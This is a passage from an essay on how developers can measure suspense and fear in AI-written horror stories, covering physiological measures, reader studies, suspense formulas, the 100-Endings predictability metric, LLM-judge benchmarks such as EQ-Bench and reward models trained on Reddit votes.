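Heart rate is a problematic measure of suspense because waiting for something bad can slow the heart. *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion* reports that people's heart rates dropped by an average of 4.4 beats per minute when they might get an electric shock, compared with 3.0 when they knew they were safe. Their skin conductance rose more under threat, so they weren't relaxed. The researchers interpret the pattern as freezing, the stillness of an animal that has noticed a predator. Martin describes something similar in people who watched unpleasant film clips while standing on a platform that measured their balance. They swayed less, and their hearts slowed.

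A sudden fright, by contrast, speeds up the heart. *(Re)Considering the jump scare in four elements* lists a faster heartbeat among the signs of the startle reflex, along with blinking and dilated pupils. If a film shows a dark landing for two minutes and then a door slams, the viewer's heart may slow during the wait and speed up at the slam. A developer who rewards a faster heart would give the wait a low score and the slam a high one, even if the wait was what kept the viewer awake that night. A model trained on that score would learn to favor sudden shocks over slow suspense.

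The heart slows during some tense waits but not all. In McCall and colleagues' virtual laboratory, heart rate was higher in scenes that participants rated more threatening. After the researchers controlled for threat, creepiness and unpredictability made no detectable difference to heart rate, though many ghost stories depend on those qualities. Researchers can't tell whether a reader with a slow heart rate is bored or frozen with fear unless they know what was happening in the story.

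This bias should matter less for prose than for an audio drama or a game. But the findings about shocks, planks and haunted houses give little reason to trust a smartwatch to measure how frightening a written ghost story is.

### Watching what readers do

A developer can also record behaviour, such as whether readers turn the page, where they stop and whether they ask for another story. This costs little on a website and doesn't interrupt readers. It also measures something writers care about, since suspense is supposed to keep people reading.

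The same action can have opposite causes. A reader may stop because the story is boring or because it is too frightening. A reader may continue because they feel suspense, because they are curious or because the study pays them to finish. Asking readers a short question when they stop would help to separate these cases.

Reading speed doesn't seem to work as a substitute measure of suspense. In the "Sandman" study, average suspense and reading speed were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08, though one might expect people to read tense passages faster or more slowly.

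### An early test of a horror-writing system

Before today's language models existed, researchers were already measuring whether machine-written stories frightened people. In October 2017, an MIT project called Shelley wrote horror on Twitter. MIT Media Lab's *Can AI learn to scare us* describes how the system posted the opening of a story every hour and invited anyone to continue it. Shelley's results can't be used to judge current models, but the test is still instructive.

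*Shelley* (Yanardag Delul, Cebrian and Rahwan, 2021) describes a system trained on about 134,500 stories from the Reddit horror forum r/nosleep. The researchers also asked 300 people to rate short passages from 1 to 5 for scariness, and trained a second program on those ratings to choose the scariest of ten possible continuations. Twitter users wrote more than 500 stories with the system, which is good evidence that they enjoyed using it but doesn't show that the stories frightened them.

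The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 105 people. Each read one story, from one of three groups:

- stories that the system had written alone
- stories that the system had begun and Twitter users had helped to continue
- extracts of the same length from older published stories, such as one about a camping trip, which served as a neutral comparison

Afterwards the participants filled in two standard questionnaires. One asked how calm, tense, upset, relaxed, content and worried they felt. The other asked about ten feelings, five of them negative: afraid, nervous, upset, hostile and ashamed. People who had read either kind of horror story scored significantly higher on anxiety and on negative feeling than those who had read the older fiction. Positive feelings such as "inspired" and "alert" didn't differ significantly.

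Asking about mood was sensible because it is less leading than asking "How scary was that?" But the negative score combines fear with hostility and shame, so a story that annoyed people could raise it. Confusing prose might similarly raise the anxiety score by leaving a reader tense and less content. A horror story and an account of a camping trip differ in coherence, period and style as well as in threat. A better comparison would have included human-written horror and equally clumsy machine-written stories with nothing frightening in them.

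Yanardag Delul and colleagues report paired t-tests, which are meant for two scores from the same person or from matched people, but each person in their study read only one kind of story. The differences may well be real, but the exact significance levels are hard to trust.

### What can go wrong when readers are the instrument

Asking readers is expensive, mostly because small differences take a lot of people to detect. A common rule of thumb is

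readers needed per version ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the difference between two versions' average ratings, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread). This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Suppose ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2. To detect a difference of one point, a developer needs about 64 readers for each version. For a difference of 0.4 points, the number is 400. The developer must then repeat this with many stories, because a model that wrote one good ghost story may have been lucky.

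The same readers can't judge every version, either. Someone who has read Joan's forewarned version will remember the man on the attic stairs when they read the plain one. Researchers disagree about whether people can feel suspense again once they know the outcome, a puzzle known as the paradox of suspense. For testing drafts, it is safer to recruit new readers for each version. Testers who regularly read the same model's work may also get used to its techniques.

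Participants may give the answer they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who signs up for a "horror story study" can guess that the researcher wants high fear ratings. Haunted-house visitors have a different reason to report fear, because they paid to be frightened. Researchers can reduce the demand effect by mixing in stories that aren't meant to be frightening, asking about several emotions and hiding which version they hope will score higher.

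A study that uses disturbing material should warn people about it, but the warning could make a story more frightening. Martin describes an experiment in which adults who were told beforehand about the events in four horror films found the films more frightening and upsetting. Every group should therefore see the same warning, and developers shouldn't compare scores from studies that worded it differently.

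Finally, readers need to rate fear, disgust and enjoyment on separate scales. McCall and colleagues had people rate a virtual laboratory on 14 words, using sliders from 0 to 100. It averaged 65 for "creepy", 53 for "frightening" and 43 for "enjoyable", while "disgusting" stayed near the bottom. Separate ratings are also needed to test whether frightening people more makes them enjoy a story more.

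The sliders also revealed an effect that a checklist of horror techniques would have missed. In one part of the study, some participants explored to music from a horror film and others to fairly neutral music. The researchers expected the horror music to strengthen people's reactions, but ratings across the 14 words averaged 30 with the horror music and 40 with the neutral music. The clearest difference was that the neutral music made the world seem more unpredictable.

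That result was useful, but the ratings didn't explain it. Perhaps people knew what to expect from the horror music, or perhaps they found it corny. Similarly, readers' ratings of Joan's evening could show that the forewarned version is more suspenseful than the plain one, but not why the extra sentence works or whether a similar sentence would work in another story.

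## The case for measuring how the story handles uncertainty

A theory of suspense could explain why the extra sentence about the man on the attic stairs works. On this view, suspense depends on what readers know, expect and are waiting to find out, all of which the writer controls by choosing what to reveal and when. The sentence works because it gives readers an outcome to wait for, and any sentence that does the same in another story should work there too. A developer could therefore calculate how suspenseful Joan's evening is from the story's structure, and use readers only to check the theory.

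### From event order to escape routes

In Brewer and Lichtenstein's structural-affect theory, whether a reader feels suspense, surprise or curiosity depends on when the writer reveals the event that starts the action, such as the man sitting down on the attic stairs. A developer can use this to predict which emotion a story will produce, but not how strong it will be. For example, the version that forewarns the reader would count as suspense whether the man was dangerous or harmless.

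The psychologists Richard Gerrig and Allan Bernardo proposed in 1994 that suspense grows as the hero's ways out become fewer or less promising. *Dramatis* (O'Neill and Riedl, 2014) describes their example from the novel *Casino Royale*. Someone is holding a gun to James Bond's back, and Ian Fleming keeps suggesting ways for Bond to escape and then ruling them out. To do the same for Joan, a writer could mention the telephone in the hall and then reveal that the line has been dead since lunch, which takes away a way out without adding a new threat.

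Lehne and Koelsch give more weight to the stakes. In their model, tension rises with the spread in how desirable the expected outcomes are, so a story that could end in rescue or murder is tenser than one that could end in a good dinner or an average one. They leave open whether the range or the variance of the outcomes matters more. The difference is important for horror because a one-in-a-thousand chance of murder widens the range as much as an even chance does but adds far less to the variance. They also suggest that helplessness adds to the tension, since readers can see the danger but can't warn Joan.

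### A formula for suspense

Three economists turned the idea into mathematics. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, wanted to explain why people enjoy following matches and murder mysteries when they can't do anything with the information. They defined both emotions by changes in belief:

suspense(t) = E[ Σ (p(t+1) − p(t))² ]

surprise(t) = Σ (p(t) − p(t−1))²

Here p(t) is the probability a reader gives to an outcome at moment t, Σ sums over all possible outcomes, and E is the average over everything that might come next. Suspense is how much the reader expects these probabilities to change, and surprise is how much they have just changed.

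Suppose readers of the forewarned version give Joan a 0.5 chance of surviving the night. They expect the next paragraph to raise that to 0.9 if she notices the attic door and runs, or lower it to 0.1 if she walks past it. They think the two outcomes are equally likely. Her chance of survival will move by 0.4 either way, and 0.4² is 0.16. Her chance of death will move by the same amount, which adds another 0.16, so suspense is 0.32.

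Now suppose the writer adds thunder, a bloodstained glove and a second knife, but readers don't believe any of it will affect whether Joan lives. They expect her chance of survival to stay at 0.5, so the expected change is 0 and so is the suspense. A threat that does affect her chances but arrives without warning, such as the second man in the bloody version, produces surprise. He adds suspense only if he gives readers something further to wait for.

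The formula also shows why revealing things gradually makes a story more suspenseful. Sensible readers can't expect to become more hopeful on average, or they would be more hopeful already. So in a story that starts at even odds and ends with the outcome settled, the expected squared changes always add up to 0.5, however the writer spreads them out. In their main version, Ely and colleagues take the square root of each moment's suspense before adding the moments together, so one large change counts for less than the same total spread over many moments. Settling everything at once gives √0.5, or about 0.71, while spreading the change evenly over ten moments gives 10 × √0.05, or about 2.24.

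They find that suspense is greatest when plot twists become larger and rarer as the story goes on. Near the end, readers are almost sure what will happen, so only a complete reversal could change their minds much. Such reversals have to be unlikely, or readers would have no reason to be almost sure.

The basic formula gives the same weight to Joan's survival and the colour of her curtains. Ely and colleagues address this by letting the weight vary by outcome. Readers of a mystery, for example, may care a lot about whether the hero is the murderer and hardly at all about which of two minor characters did it. But somebody has to choose the weights, and the formula provides no way to do so. It also doesn't distinguish hope from fear. A reader waiting to learn whether Joan has won a prize could score exactly the same as one waiting to learn whether she will be killed, so the formula can measure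 suspense but not fear.

The theories also disagree about a hero who is nearly doomed. Suppose Joan has lost the telephone, the back door and the neighbours, and her chance of survival has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. For Gerrig and Bernardo, suspense has risen because she has fewer ways out. Under the economists' unweighted formula, the most suspense the next moment can create has fallen from 0.5 to 0.18, because readers are already fairly sure of the ending. Most thriller writers would probably agree with Gerrig and Bernardo. A supporter of the formula could increase the weight on the grounds that readers care more about Joan by then, but if the weights can change after the fact, the formula will fit almost anything.

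The best direct tests used cards. Li, Bramley and Gureckis (2019), in *The critical moment is coming*, had people play a game based on blackjack and compared their suspense with several definitions. The economists' formula matched it better than rival definitions, including some based only on how uncertain the player was at that moment. A later study, *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021), also supported the formula. This is good evidence that people feel suspense about information they expect to receive. But everyone knows what counts as winning a card game, and researchers can calculate the odds from the cards, which they can't do for the odds a reader gives Joan.

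### Programs that look for a way out

O'Neill and Riedl got round the missing odds by having a program look for escape routes. Their system, Dramatis, can't read prose, so each story has to be translated into a sequence of actions in symbolic logic. It then works roughly like this:

1. The program compares the story with a library of typical situations, such as a spy at a bar, to predict what might go wrong. The spy might drink poison, for example.
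2. It looks for the plan that a reader would think most likely to save the hero.
3. It estimates how easily that plan would come to mind, using a model of what the reader remembers at that point. Plans that involve recently mentioned people and objects come to mind more easily.
4. The harder the plan is to think of, the higher the suspense score.

To test Dramatis, O'Neill and Riedl adapted scenes from three films and wrote a second version of each that they expected to be less suspenseful. In *Casino Royale*, for instance, they introduced the antidote to Bond's poison sooner. Thirty-two people read all six versions. They chose the original as more suspenseful by 31 to 1 for *Casino Royale*, 23 to 9 for a *Harry Potter* scene and 18 to 14 for *Rear Window*. Dramatis also scored all three originals higher.

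Random guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight, so this is weak support. The sizes of the differences don't match readers' judgments either. Dramatis gave the original *Rear Window* scene more than three times the score of the altered one, although readers found little difference in suspense between them. When O'Neill and Riedl removed the memory model, the program rated the two versions almost equal. They counted that against the simpler program, but the result looks similar to the readers' judgments.

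Riedl later used the same theory to write stories rather than score them. In *Creating Suspenseful Stories*, he and Kaige Xie had a language model invent a hero, a goal and a disaster that would follow if the hero failed. They then asked the model for the hero's most promising plan and for a reason why it wouldn't work. They repeated this, each time asking for a new plan that took the earlier failures into account, and let the last plan succeed. Finally, the model expanded the outline into chapters.

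Readers found these stories more suspenseful than ones the same model wrote from a simple request, by 84.9 percent to 11.8 percent, with the rest undecided. They also preferred these stories to ones from Re3, a system built for long fiction, by 81.1 percent to 6.8 percent, so length is unlikely to explain the result. The model was GPT-3.5, and a current model might gain less from the help.

The method's success doesn't show that shrinking escape routes are the reason. Xie and Riedl also tried a much simpler prompt, which told the model only that the hero tries something and fails, tries something else and fails, and then succeeds. Its stories beat those from the simple request by 72.3 percent to 12.7 percent. The full method did better still, but the pattern of failure alone accounts for much of the benefit. When asked whether the hero's successive plans seemed less and less likely to work,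 as the theory requires, only 55.1 percent of readers said yes.

### Looking one sentence ahead

Dramatis needs every story translated by hand. In *Modelling Suspense in Short Stories as Uncertainty Reduction over Neural Representation*, Wilmot and Keller (2020) designed a measure for ordinary text. They trained a neural network to turn each sentence, along with what came before it, into a list of numbers representing the current state of the story. At each sentence, they took up to 100 possible next sentences and scored suspense as the average distance from the current list to the lists for those sentences, giving more weight to the likelier ones. They scored surprise as the distance from the previous list to the current one.

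Five people read each of 100 amateur stories from Reddit and marked whether each sentence raised or lowered the tension. The program's suspense scores correlated with a typical rater's at 0.710, almost the same as the correlation between two raters (0.711). Its surprise scores did worse, at 0.504, which fits the idea that suspense comes from anticipating what happens next. In earlier tests, giving more weight to sentences with emotional wording made the predictions worse, which is some evidence against measuring tension by counting words such as "blood".

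A correlation as high as that between two people is impressive, but there are three reasons to be careful with it. The raters' curves tended to climb for most of the story and flatten near the end, so a program could do well by producing scores that rise. Wilmot and Keller compared their program with four simpler measures, none of which was a steadily rising line. They also asked raters to take the character's perspective, which would be the wrong instruction for Joan's story, because she doesn't know that anyone is on the attic stairs. Looking two or three sentences ahead never improved the predictions, though the man on the stairs makes readers wonder about something that may be pages away. Wilmot and Keller themselves say that the program most likely responds to wording that accompanies dramatic changes, without really understanding events.

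### Surprises that make sense afterwards

A random event, such as a piano falling on a character, can surprise any reader. In *A Theoretical Framework for Evaluating Narrative Surprise in Large Language Models* (2025), Bissell, Paulin and Piper tried to find out what separates a good surprise from a random one. They cut off 30 amateur mystery stories just before the solution and gave each four endings: the author's own, two by GPT-4o and one by the small model Phi-3. Four students with a background in literary studies rated all 120 endings on a five-point scale for each of six criteria and chose the most surprising ending to each story.

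The table's last column gives the odds ratio, the factor by which each extra point on the scale multiplied an ending's odds of being the most surprising.

| Criterion | What a high rating means | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Initiatory | The ending reveals an earlier event that caused the mystery | 1.42 |
| Post-dictable | Everything makes sense looking back | 1.33 |
| Important | The ending matters to the protagonist | 1.30 (not significant) |
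| Immutability violation | The ending contradicts a basic fact of the story's world | 1.05 (not significant) |
| Positive valence | Things turn out well for the protagonist | 0.77 |
| Predictable | A typical reader could have guessed it | 0.61 |

An extra point for predictability cut the odds by 39 percent, but endings did better when they explained the mystery and left no loose ends. In one story, a British agent learns that a Soviet spy who always wore a red scarf has been murdered, then sees a red scarf in a colleague's car. In the author's ending, the colleague is working for the Soviets and killed the spy for defecting. GPT-4o's ending revealed that the spy was alive and had known the hero all along, which nothing earlier in the story had set up.

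The students chose the author's ending 58 times out of 120, one of GPT-4o's two endings 58 times, and Phi-3's 4 times. The same students rated the endings on the criteria and picked the winners, so some may have given an ending high marks because they already liked its twist. Still, the result suggests that after developers check that readers didn't see an ending coming, they should also check that it makes sense once readers know it.

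### How the 100-Endings metric works

*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to measure a story's uncertainty. It was partly a reaction to EQ-Bench, a popular test on which an LLM judge scores model-written stories above fiction from the *New Yorker*. Its 100-Endings metric has a model guess the ending repeatedly and counts how often the guess is wrong, instead of asking a model whether the story is tense.

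For one story, the procedure is:

1. A program splits the story into sentences and stops after each one between the 10 percent and 99 percent marks, skipping stops that follow very short sentences.
2. At every stop, a language model called Qwen3-32B reads the story so far and describes how it will end. It does this 100 times independently, with its randomness turned up so that the guesses vary.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, compares each guess with the real remainder of the story and answers yes or no to whether they match.
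4. The share of guesses that don't match is the no-rate at that point:

no-rate = number of guesses that don't match / 100

In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a married man walks a female guest home and she invites him up to see her flat. With 91 percent of the story revealed, 45 of the 100 guesses were still wrong, a no-rate of 0.45. In one wrong guess, he pulled her into an embrace.

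Sui and colleagues plot the no-rate across the story and summarise the curve in four numbers:

- Mean no-rate is the average over all the stops.
- Late no-rate is the average over the last fifth of the story.
- Retention is how much of a peak survives. If the no-rate reaches 0.80 and its lowest value over the next ten stops is 0.40, the story has retained 50 percent of that peak.
- Inflection rate is the share of stops at which the curve sharply reverses direction, forming a spike or dip whose two sides meet at an angle of 60 degrees or less after rescaling.

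The inflection rate can separate stories that the average would misrepresent. In "The Fellow", by Joy Williams, someone staying at a writers' retreat disappears during a flood, and a dog starts talking. Its mean no-rate is only 0.403, but its inflection rate is 0.339, because the ending repeatedly becomes foreseeable and then unclear again. Ludmilla Petrushevskaya's "Poor Girl" has a mean no-rate of 0.925 and an inflection rate of just 0.048. Longer stories tend to have higher inflection rates because they have more stops, so comparisons should be between stories of similar length.

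The metric takes only about three minutes per story on one graphics processor, and it is reliable. When Sui and colleagues ran it four times on the same 32 stories, the average no-rate varied by about 0.001. They make no claims about stories longer than 5,000 words. Nobody could guess the end of a novel from its first chapter, so the no-rate would start near 1 and stay there.

### What the scores show

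Sui and colleagues scored 261 *New Yorker* stories, two sets of amateur stories and 320 stories by ten models that did well on EQ-Bench:

| Stories | Mean no-rate | Late no-rate | Retention | Inflection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 | 52% | 0.200 |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur, selected) | 0.693 | 0.311 | 39% | 0.128 |
| StoryStar (amateur, unselected) | 0.656 | 0.375 | 35% | 0.166 |
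| Ten leading models | 0.630 | 0.215 | 23% | 0.106 |

The averages are fairly close, and the biggest difference is near the end. When at least four-fifths of a story had been revealed, most guesses were still wrong for the *New Yorker* stories, while nearly 80% were right for the models' stories.

The *New Yorker* stories were more than twice as long on average, but they still had the highest late no-rate when Sui and colleagues compared stories of similar length. Genre is harder to rule out as an explanation. For love stories, the mean no-rate was 0.746 for the *New Yorker* and 0.564 for the models. For ghost and horror stories, the figures were 0.680 and 0.665, and the *New Yorker* figure came from only five stories. The overall gap therefore may not apply to horror.

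The models' stories may also be less predictable to people than they were to Qwen. Language models tend to write similar plots, so one model may be unusually good at predicting what another will write. Sui and colleagues didn't use Qwen to write any of the stories in their planning experiment, so it wasn't predicting its own work, but it may still share habits with the models that wrote them.

That experiment tested whether planning could keep the ending open for longer. First, a model listed seven key scenes from a well-known story, such as Shirley Jackson's "The Lottery", and the technique used in each. It then adapted the list to a new idea, specifying what each scene should reveal, what it should withhold and how the stakes should rise. Finally, it wrote the story from the plan.

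Late no-rate rose from 0.137 to 0.340 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.185 to 0.296 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.329 to 0.443 for GPT-5.2. All three increases were statistically significant, but the models still fell well short of the *New Yorker*. The mean no-rate rose significantly for the two Claude models but not for GPT-5.2. Skipping the study of a famous story made no detectable difference for Sonnet, so most of the improvement seems to come from the detailed plan.

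One pair of stories shows what the planning changed. The prompt asked for a famous actor who hides from photographers in a Welsh bookshop, and for a quiet, ambiguous ending. Without a plan, Sonnet had the bookseller invite him into the back room for tea about two-thirds of the way through. Their attraction was then obvious, and the no-rate fell to 0.29. In the planned version, they parted without mentioning their attraction, and the bookseller noticed and corrected a mistake in her accounts. The no-rate stayed above 0.85 until 85 percent of the way through. The mistake in the accounts was very hard to predict, but hardly any readers would have been waiting to find out about it.

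### Testing the metric on readers

There is little direct evidence that readers feel more tension when a story has a high no-rate. Five humanities scholars read six model-written stories and rated from 1 to 5 how well each sustained its tension. Their average ratings correlated with the no-rate at 0.657. With only six stories, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.50 to 1.00, so the true correlation could be anywhere from moderately negative to perfect. Sui and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on other comparisons. For example, the ratings and the no-rate put 11 of the 15 possible pairs of stories in the same order.

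Their figures contradict their description of the four disagreements as between stories with similar no-rates. One story had a no-rate of 0.449 and another 0.685, and readers found the first slightly tenser. That gap of 0.24 is larger than the one between the *New Yorker* and the models. Two other stories had almost identical no-rates, 0.865 and 0.858, but readers rated them 2.6 and 4.8 on average.

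The instructions may also have produced some of the agreement. They defined tension as the gap between what readers know and what they still need to find out, and excluded suspense "in the thriller sense". Sui and colleagues are encouraged that the scholars often mentioned predictability in their comments, since the instructions didn't mention prediction. But the rating scale described a story that deserves a 2 as "largely predictable" in its second half. The scholars were therefore rating something close to what the metric calculates, and a developer who wants a thriller needs to know about the kind of suspense the scholars were told to ignore.

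Three of the scholars also checked the smaller model's yes-or-no verdicts on 600 guesses. Where two scholars agreed, the model gave the same answer 68.3 percent of the time. It agreed with individual scholars 62.9 percent of the time, while the scholars agreed with each other 70.5 percent of the time. The model was weakest towards the end of the stories, where its agreement with scholars beyond chance was 0.271, compared with 0.495 between scholars. This weakness matters because the metric finds its largest differences in the late no-rate.

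The model and the scholars probably disagreed partly because they applied different standards. The model's prompt accepts a guess that has "similar characters involved, similar types of events, or a matching emotional arc", though Sui and colleagues call this standard strict. The scholars could answer yes only if the specific event happened.

The choice of judge could even change the conclusion about planning. In this sample of six stories, each checked at five points, the planned stories had a slightly higher no-rate than the unplanned ones by the model's verdicts (0.690 against 0.670). Using the scholars' verdicts, Sui and colleagues estimated a lower rate for the planned stories (0.580 against 0.670). They treat this reversal only as a warning because the sample is so small. It doesn't overturn the main experiment, but the planning gains need confirmation from people.

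### Unpredictable endings and tense ones

Even with a perfect judge, the no-rate would measure something different from suspense as the economists define it. Suppose readers know that a bomb is under the table and that the people sitting there will either get out or die. If the guesses split evenly between the two endings, half will be right, and the no-rate will be 0.5. Now take a story about a man choosing lunch from ten equally likely dishes. About 90 of 100 guesses will be wrong, so the no-rate will be about 0.9, though few readers will find the story suspenseful.

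The metric may also penalise forewarning, which Hitchcock and Lessing recommended for creating suspense. Once a narrator has mentioned the bomb, a model can guess that it will go off, but if the narrator hides the bomb, the explosion is almost impossible to guess. According to structural-affect theory, mentioning the bomb produces suspense and hiding it produces surprise, yet the story with the hidden bomb could easily have the higher no-rate. The metric seems best suited to detecting stories that withhold information, including mysteries and much literary fiction.

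Sui and colleagues admit a more basic flaw in the metric, that incoherent stories also resist prediction. If someone replaced the last page of a ghost story with a page from a gardening manual, every guess would be wrong and the late no-rate would be close to 1. The bloody version of Joan's evening could also score higher for this reason, since nobody would predict a second man coming through the window. Sui and colleagues argue that unpredictability is necessary for tension but not sufficient, and recommend using the metric alongside a general test of writing quality. If readers can feel suspense about an ending they already know, as some psychologists believe, unpredictability isn't strictly necessary either.

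A general quality test may miss the problem, because an ending can be beautifully written and still have nothing to do with the story. The post-dictability question that Bissell and colleagues asked their students fits the problem better. A developer could use the no-rate to find where a draft gives away its ending, then ask readers whether the ending makes sense and whether they had been anxious to reach it.

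## The case for automatic judges and learned reward models

Asking readers soon becomes too expensive. Comparing ten versions of a model on 32 story prompts, with 64 readers for each story, takes 20,480 readings. At ten minutes a reading and $12 an hour, they cost about $41,000, and the developer must pay again after the next change to the model. Training needs far more scores. Writing eight stories for each of 5,000 prompts produces 40,000 stories in a single pass, and each story must be scored before the model can learn from it.

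Supporters of automatic judges argue that a program can predict which story people will choose without feeling fear, and that it can be useful without being right every time. Suppose readers prefer model A's stories to model B's in 60 percent of pairs, and a judge matches the readers on 68 percent of pairs and makes its mistakes at random. The judge will pick A's story 53.6 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.32). This understates A's lead, but with about eight times as many comparisons, the judge would establish that A is ahead as firmly as a perfect judge would, and automatic comparisons are cheap.

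People don't always agree with each other either. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, the trained readers had a kappa of 0.41, which means that two of them picked the same story about 70 percent of the time, assuming each was equally likely to pick either story. A judge that agrees with people that often may be about as useful as one more person.

This argument depends on the mistakes being random. If a judge consistently favours a certain kind of polish, running it on more stories only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

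### How a rubric benchmark works

EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, the test that Sui and colleagues were reacting to, gives every model the same 32 prompts. Each prompt is 75 to 560 words long and includes instructions on genre, character, setting and style. One is for a noir romance set at Coney Island in 1937. Some prompts are designed to require things that models do badly, such as humour or keeping track of where people are in a room. Each model answers every prompt three times, which makes 96 pieces.

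Claude Sonnet 4 then scores each piece on 22 criteria, including prose quality, emotional complexity and how well it follows the prompt, to produce a mark out of 100. None of the criteria directly measures tension.

Sui and colleagues published these rubric scores in 2026:

| Stories | EQ-Bench rubric score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.04 |
| *New Yorker* | 78.61 |
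| Tell Me a Story (amateur, selected) | 60.89 |
| StoryStar (amateur, unselected) | 45.81 |

The rubric clearly separates weak amateur writing from competent prose. It is less convincing at the top of the scale, where all three models score higher than the *New Yorker*. Part of that lead may come from criteria such as following the prompt, which favor stories written in response to one.

The three models are also within two points of each other, which makes it hard to say which is best. EQ-Bench therefore has the judge compare models' answers in pairs as well, and converts the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. In the standard version,

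P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of its comparisons. EQ-Bench also takes account of how big each win was, so its ratings fit this formula only roughly. Another story benchmark has gone further. According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, its later versions dropped marks out of ten altogether and use only head-to-head comparisons.

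Automatic judges tend to favour longer answers, and sometimes whichever answer comes first. According to EQ-Bench's own account, quoted in Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI*, the benchmark truncates long outputs and shows the judge each pair in both orders. It doesn't control for the judge's preference for its own writing, harshness towards erotica, or general taste in style and content.

These choices could affect horror more than most genres. Cutting a long ghost story short may remove the ending it builds toward. A judge that marks down erotica might also mark down gruesome scenes, even when the prompt calls for them.

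A gap between two EQ-Bench Elo ratings may also reflect, in part, a change of judge. Sui and colleagues examined the benchmark's files and found that when EQ-Bench switched its judge from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, it updated the rubric scores but not most of the Elo ratings. Surge AI, whose rival ranking uses human judges, reports that EQ-Bench agreed with expert writers as little as 43 percent of the time.

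### Counting clichés instead

A developer can avoid relying on a judge's tastes by using fixed rules. Novelcrafter's *NC Bench* tests models on creative writing and related tasks, and much of its prose scoring is based on simple counts. In its horror scenario, a character is alone in an isolated place at night and gradually realises that something else is there. The model is prompted to build tension "through restraint, not through gore".

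NC Bench (2026) published a full set of results for a story by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A woman named Aurora enters a magical grove in Richmond Park, hears growling, closes a portal and runs away. The program applied 30 checks, including these:

| Check | Target | Found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clichés | At most 1 in any 800 words | 1 | 100% |
| Named emotions | At most 3% of sentences | 2 in 56 sentences | 95.2% |
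| Passive voice | At most 2% of sentences | 1 in 56 sentences | 99.0% |
| Words typical of AI prose | Under 2% of words | 26 in 751 words | 0% |

The story's overall score was 78.6 percent, the unweighted average of the 30 checks. The check for clichés therefore counts no more than the check for varied paragraph length, on which the story scored 0.

Anyone can see why a story lost marks, and the same text always gets the same score. But the rules miss a lot and flag things they shouldn't. The only cliché they flagged was "The air was thick with", although Aurora's heart also pounds in her chest and her blood runs cold. One of the two phrases flagged as "named emotions" described a pendant that pulsed "with warmth". The check for technical jargon flagged "a malevolent force that made her blood run cold". The story got full marks for its dialogue tags because it had no dialogue, and lost none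 for being about 250 words shorter than the prompt required.

Under these rules, "sick with terror" would count against the bloody version of Joan's story, but the rules would hardly distinguish the plain version from the forewarned one. They can help a developer remove bad habits from horror prose, but they don't measure whether it is frightening.

The rankings also show that some of these counts have little to do with general ability. On NC Bench's *Prose Variety* leaderboard of 155 models, GPT-5.4 scored 81.3 percent, just behind Palmyra X5 and a Qwen model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 77.7 percent, slightly ahead of the much larger Claude Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 tied at 87 percent in the fantasy scenario of NC Bench's *Bad Writing Habits*.

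### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model learns from pairs of stories that people have compared, so it needs no list of rules. The simplest kind, a scalar reward model, reads one story at a time and outputs a single number. Developers usually make one by replacing a language model's final step, which predicts the next word, with a step that produces a score.

The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

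P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a model scores the forewarned version of Joan's evening 1.2 and the bloody version 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a reader will prefer the forewarned version is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69.

During training, the model's penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the story people chose. The penalty is 0.37 if they chose the forewarned version and 1.17 if they chose the bloody version. The training program adjusts the model slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this for thousands of pairs.

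A score of 1.2 means nothing by itself, because adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. No number marks where a story becomes good or frightening. The gap between two scores predicts how often readers will choose one story over the other, not how strongly they prefer it. If nine in ten readers find one story very slightly better, the model should score it much higher.

A generative reward model takes both stories together as input and generates its verdict as text. Some models output only "A" or "B", while others output their reasoning before the choice, for instance a comparison of the plots and characters.

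### Learning from Reddit votes

The hardest part is finding enough pairs. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) took its pairs from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for amateur stories, and treated the story with more votes as the preferred one. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the story with more votes had appeared later. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs with close vote counts. The longer story had won 65 percent of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

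That left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. The filtering was worth the lost data. A small reward model that Fein and colleagues trained on larger, less filtered sets of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs levelled off at 65 and 70 percent accuracy. Without the length correction, the model strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs.

Their best scalar model and their best generative model each picked the story with more votes 78 percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose judge they tried, scored 73 percent, and two small open models scored 58 and 60 percent. A developer with good training data can therefore get better predictions from a small specialised model than from a much larger general one.

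But the votes reflect what Reddit users like, including good jokes. When the researchers read 50 pairs themselves, they found that winning stories often had a twist or surprising humour. One prompt called for a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. A story about a singer who takes a bow to thunderous applause, then turns out to be washing her hair in the shower, beat one in which Satan defeats God and smears his blood on the walls of an asylum. The winner was clearly not the more frightening story. A statistical analysis of the pairs also found that voters slightly disfavoured vivid descriptions of pain, illness and death.

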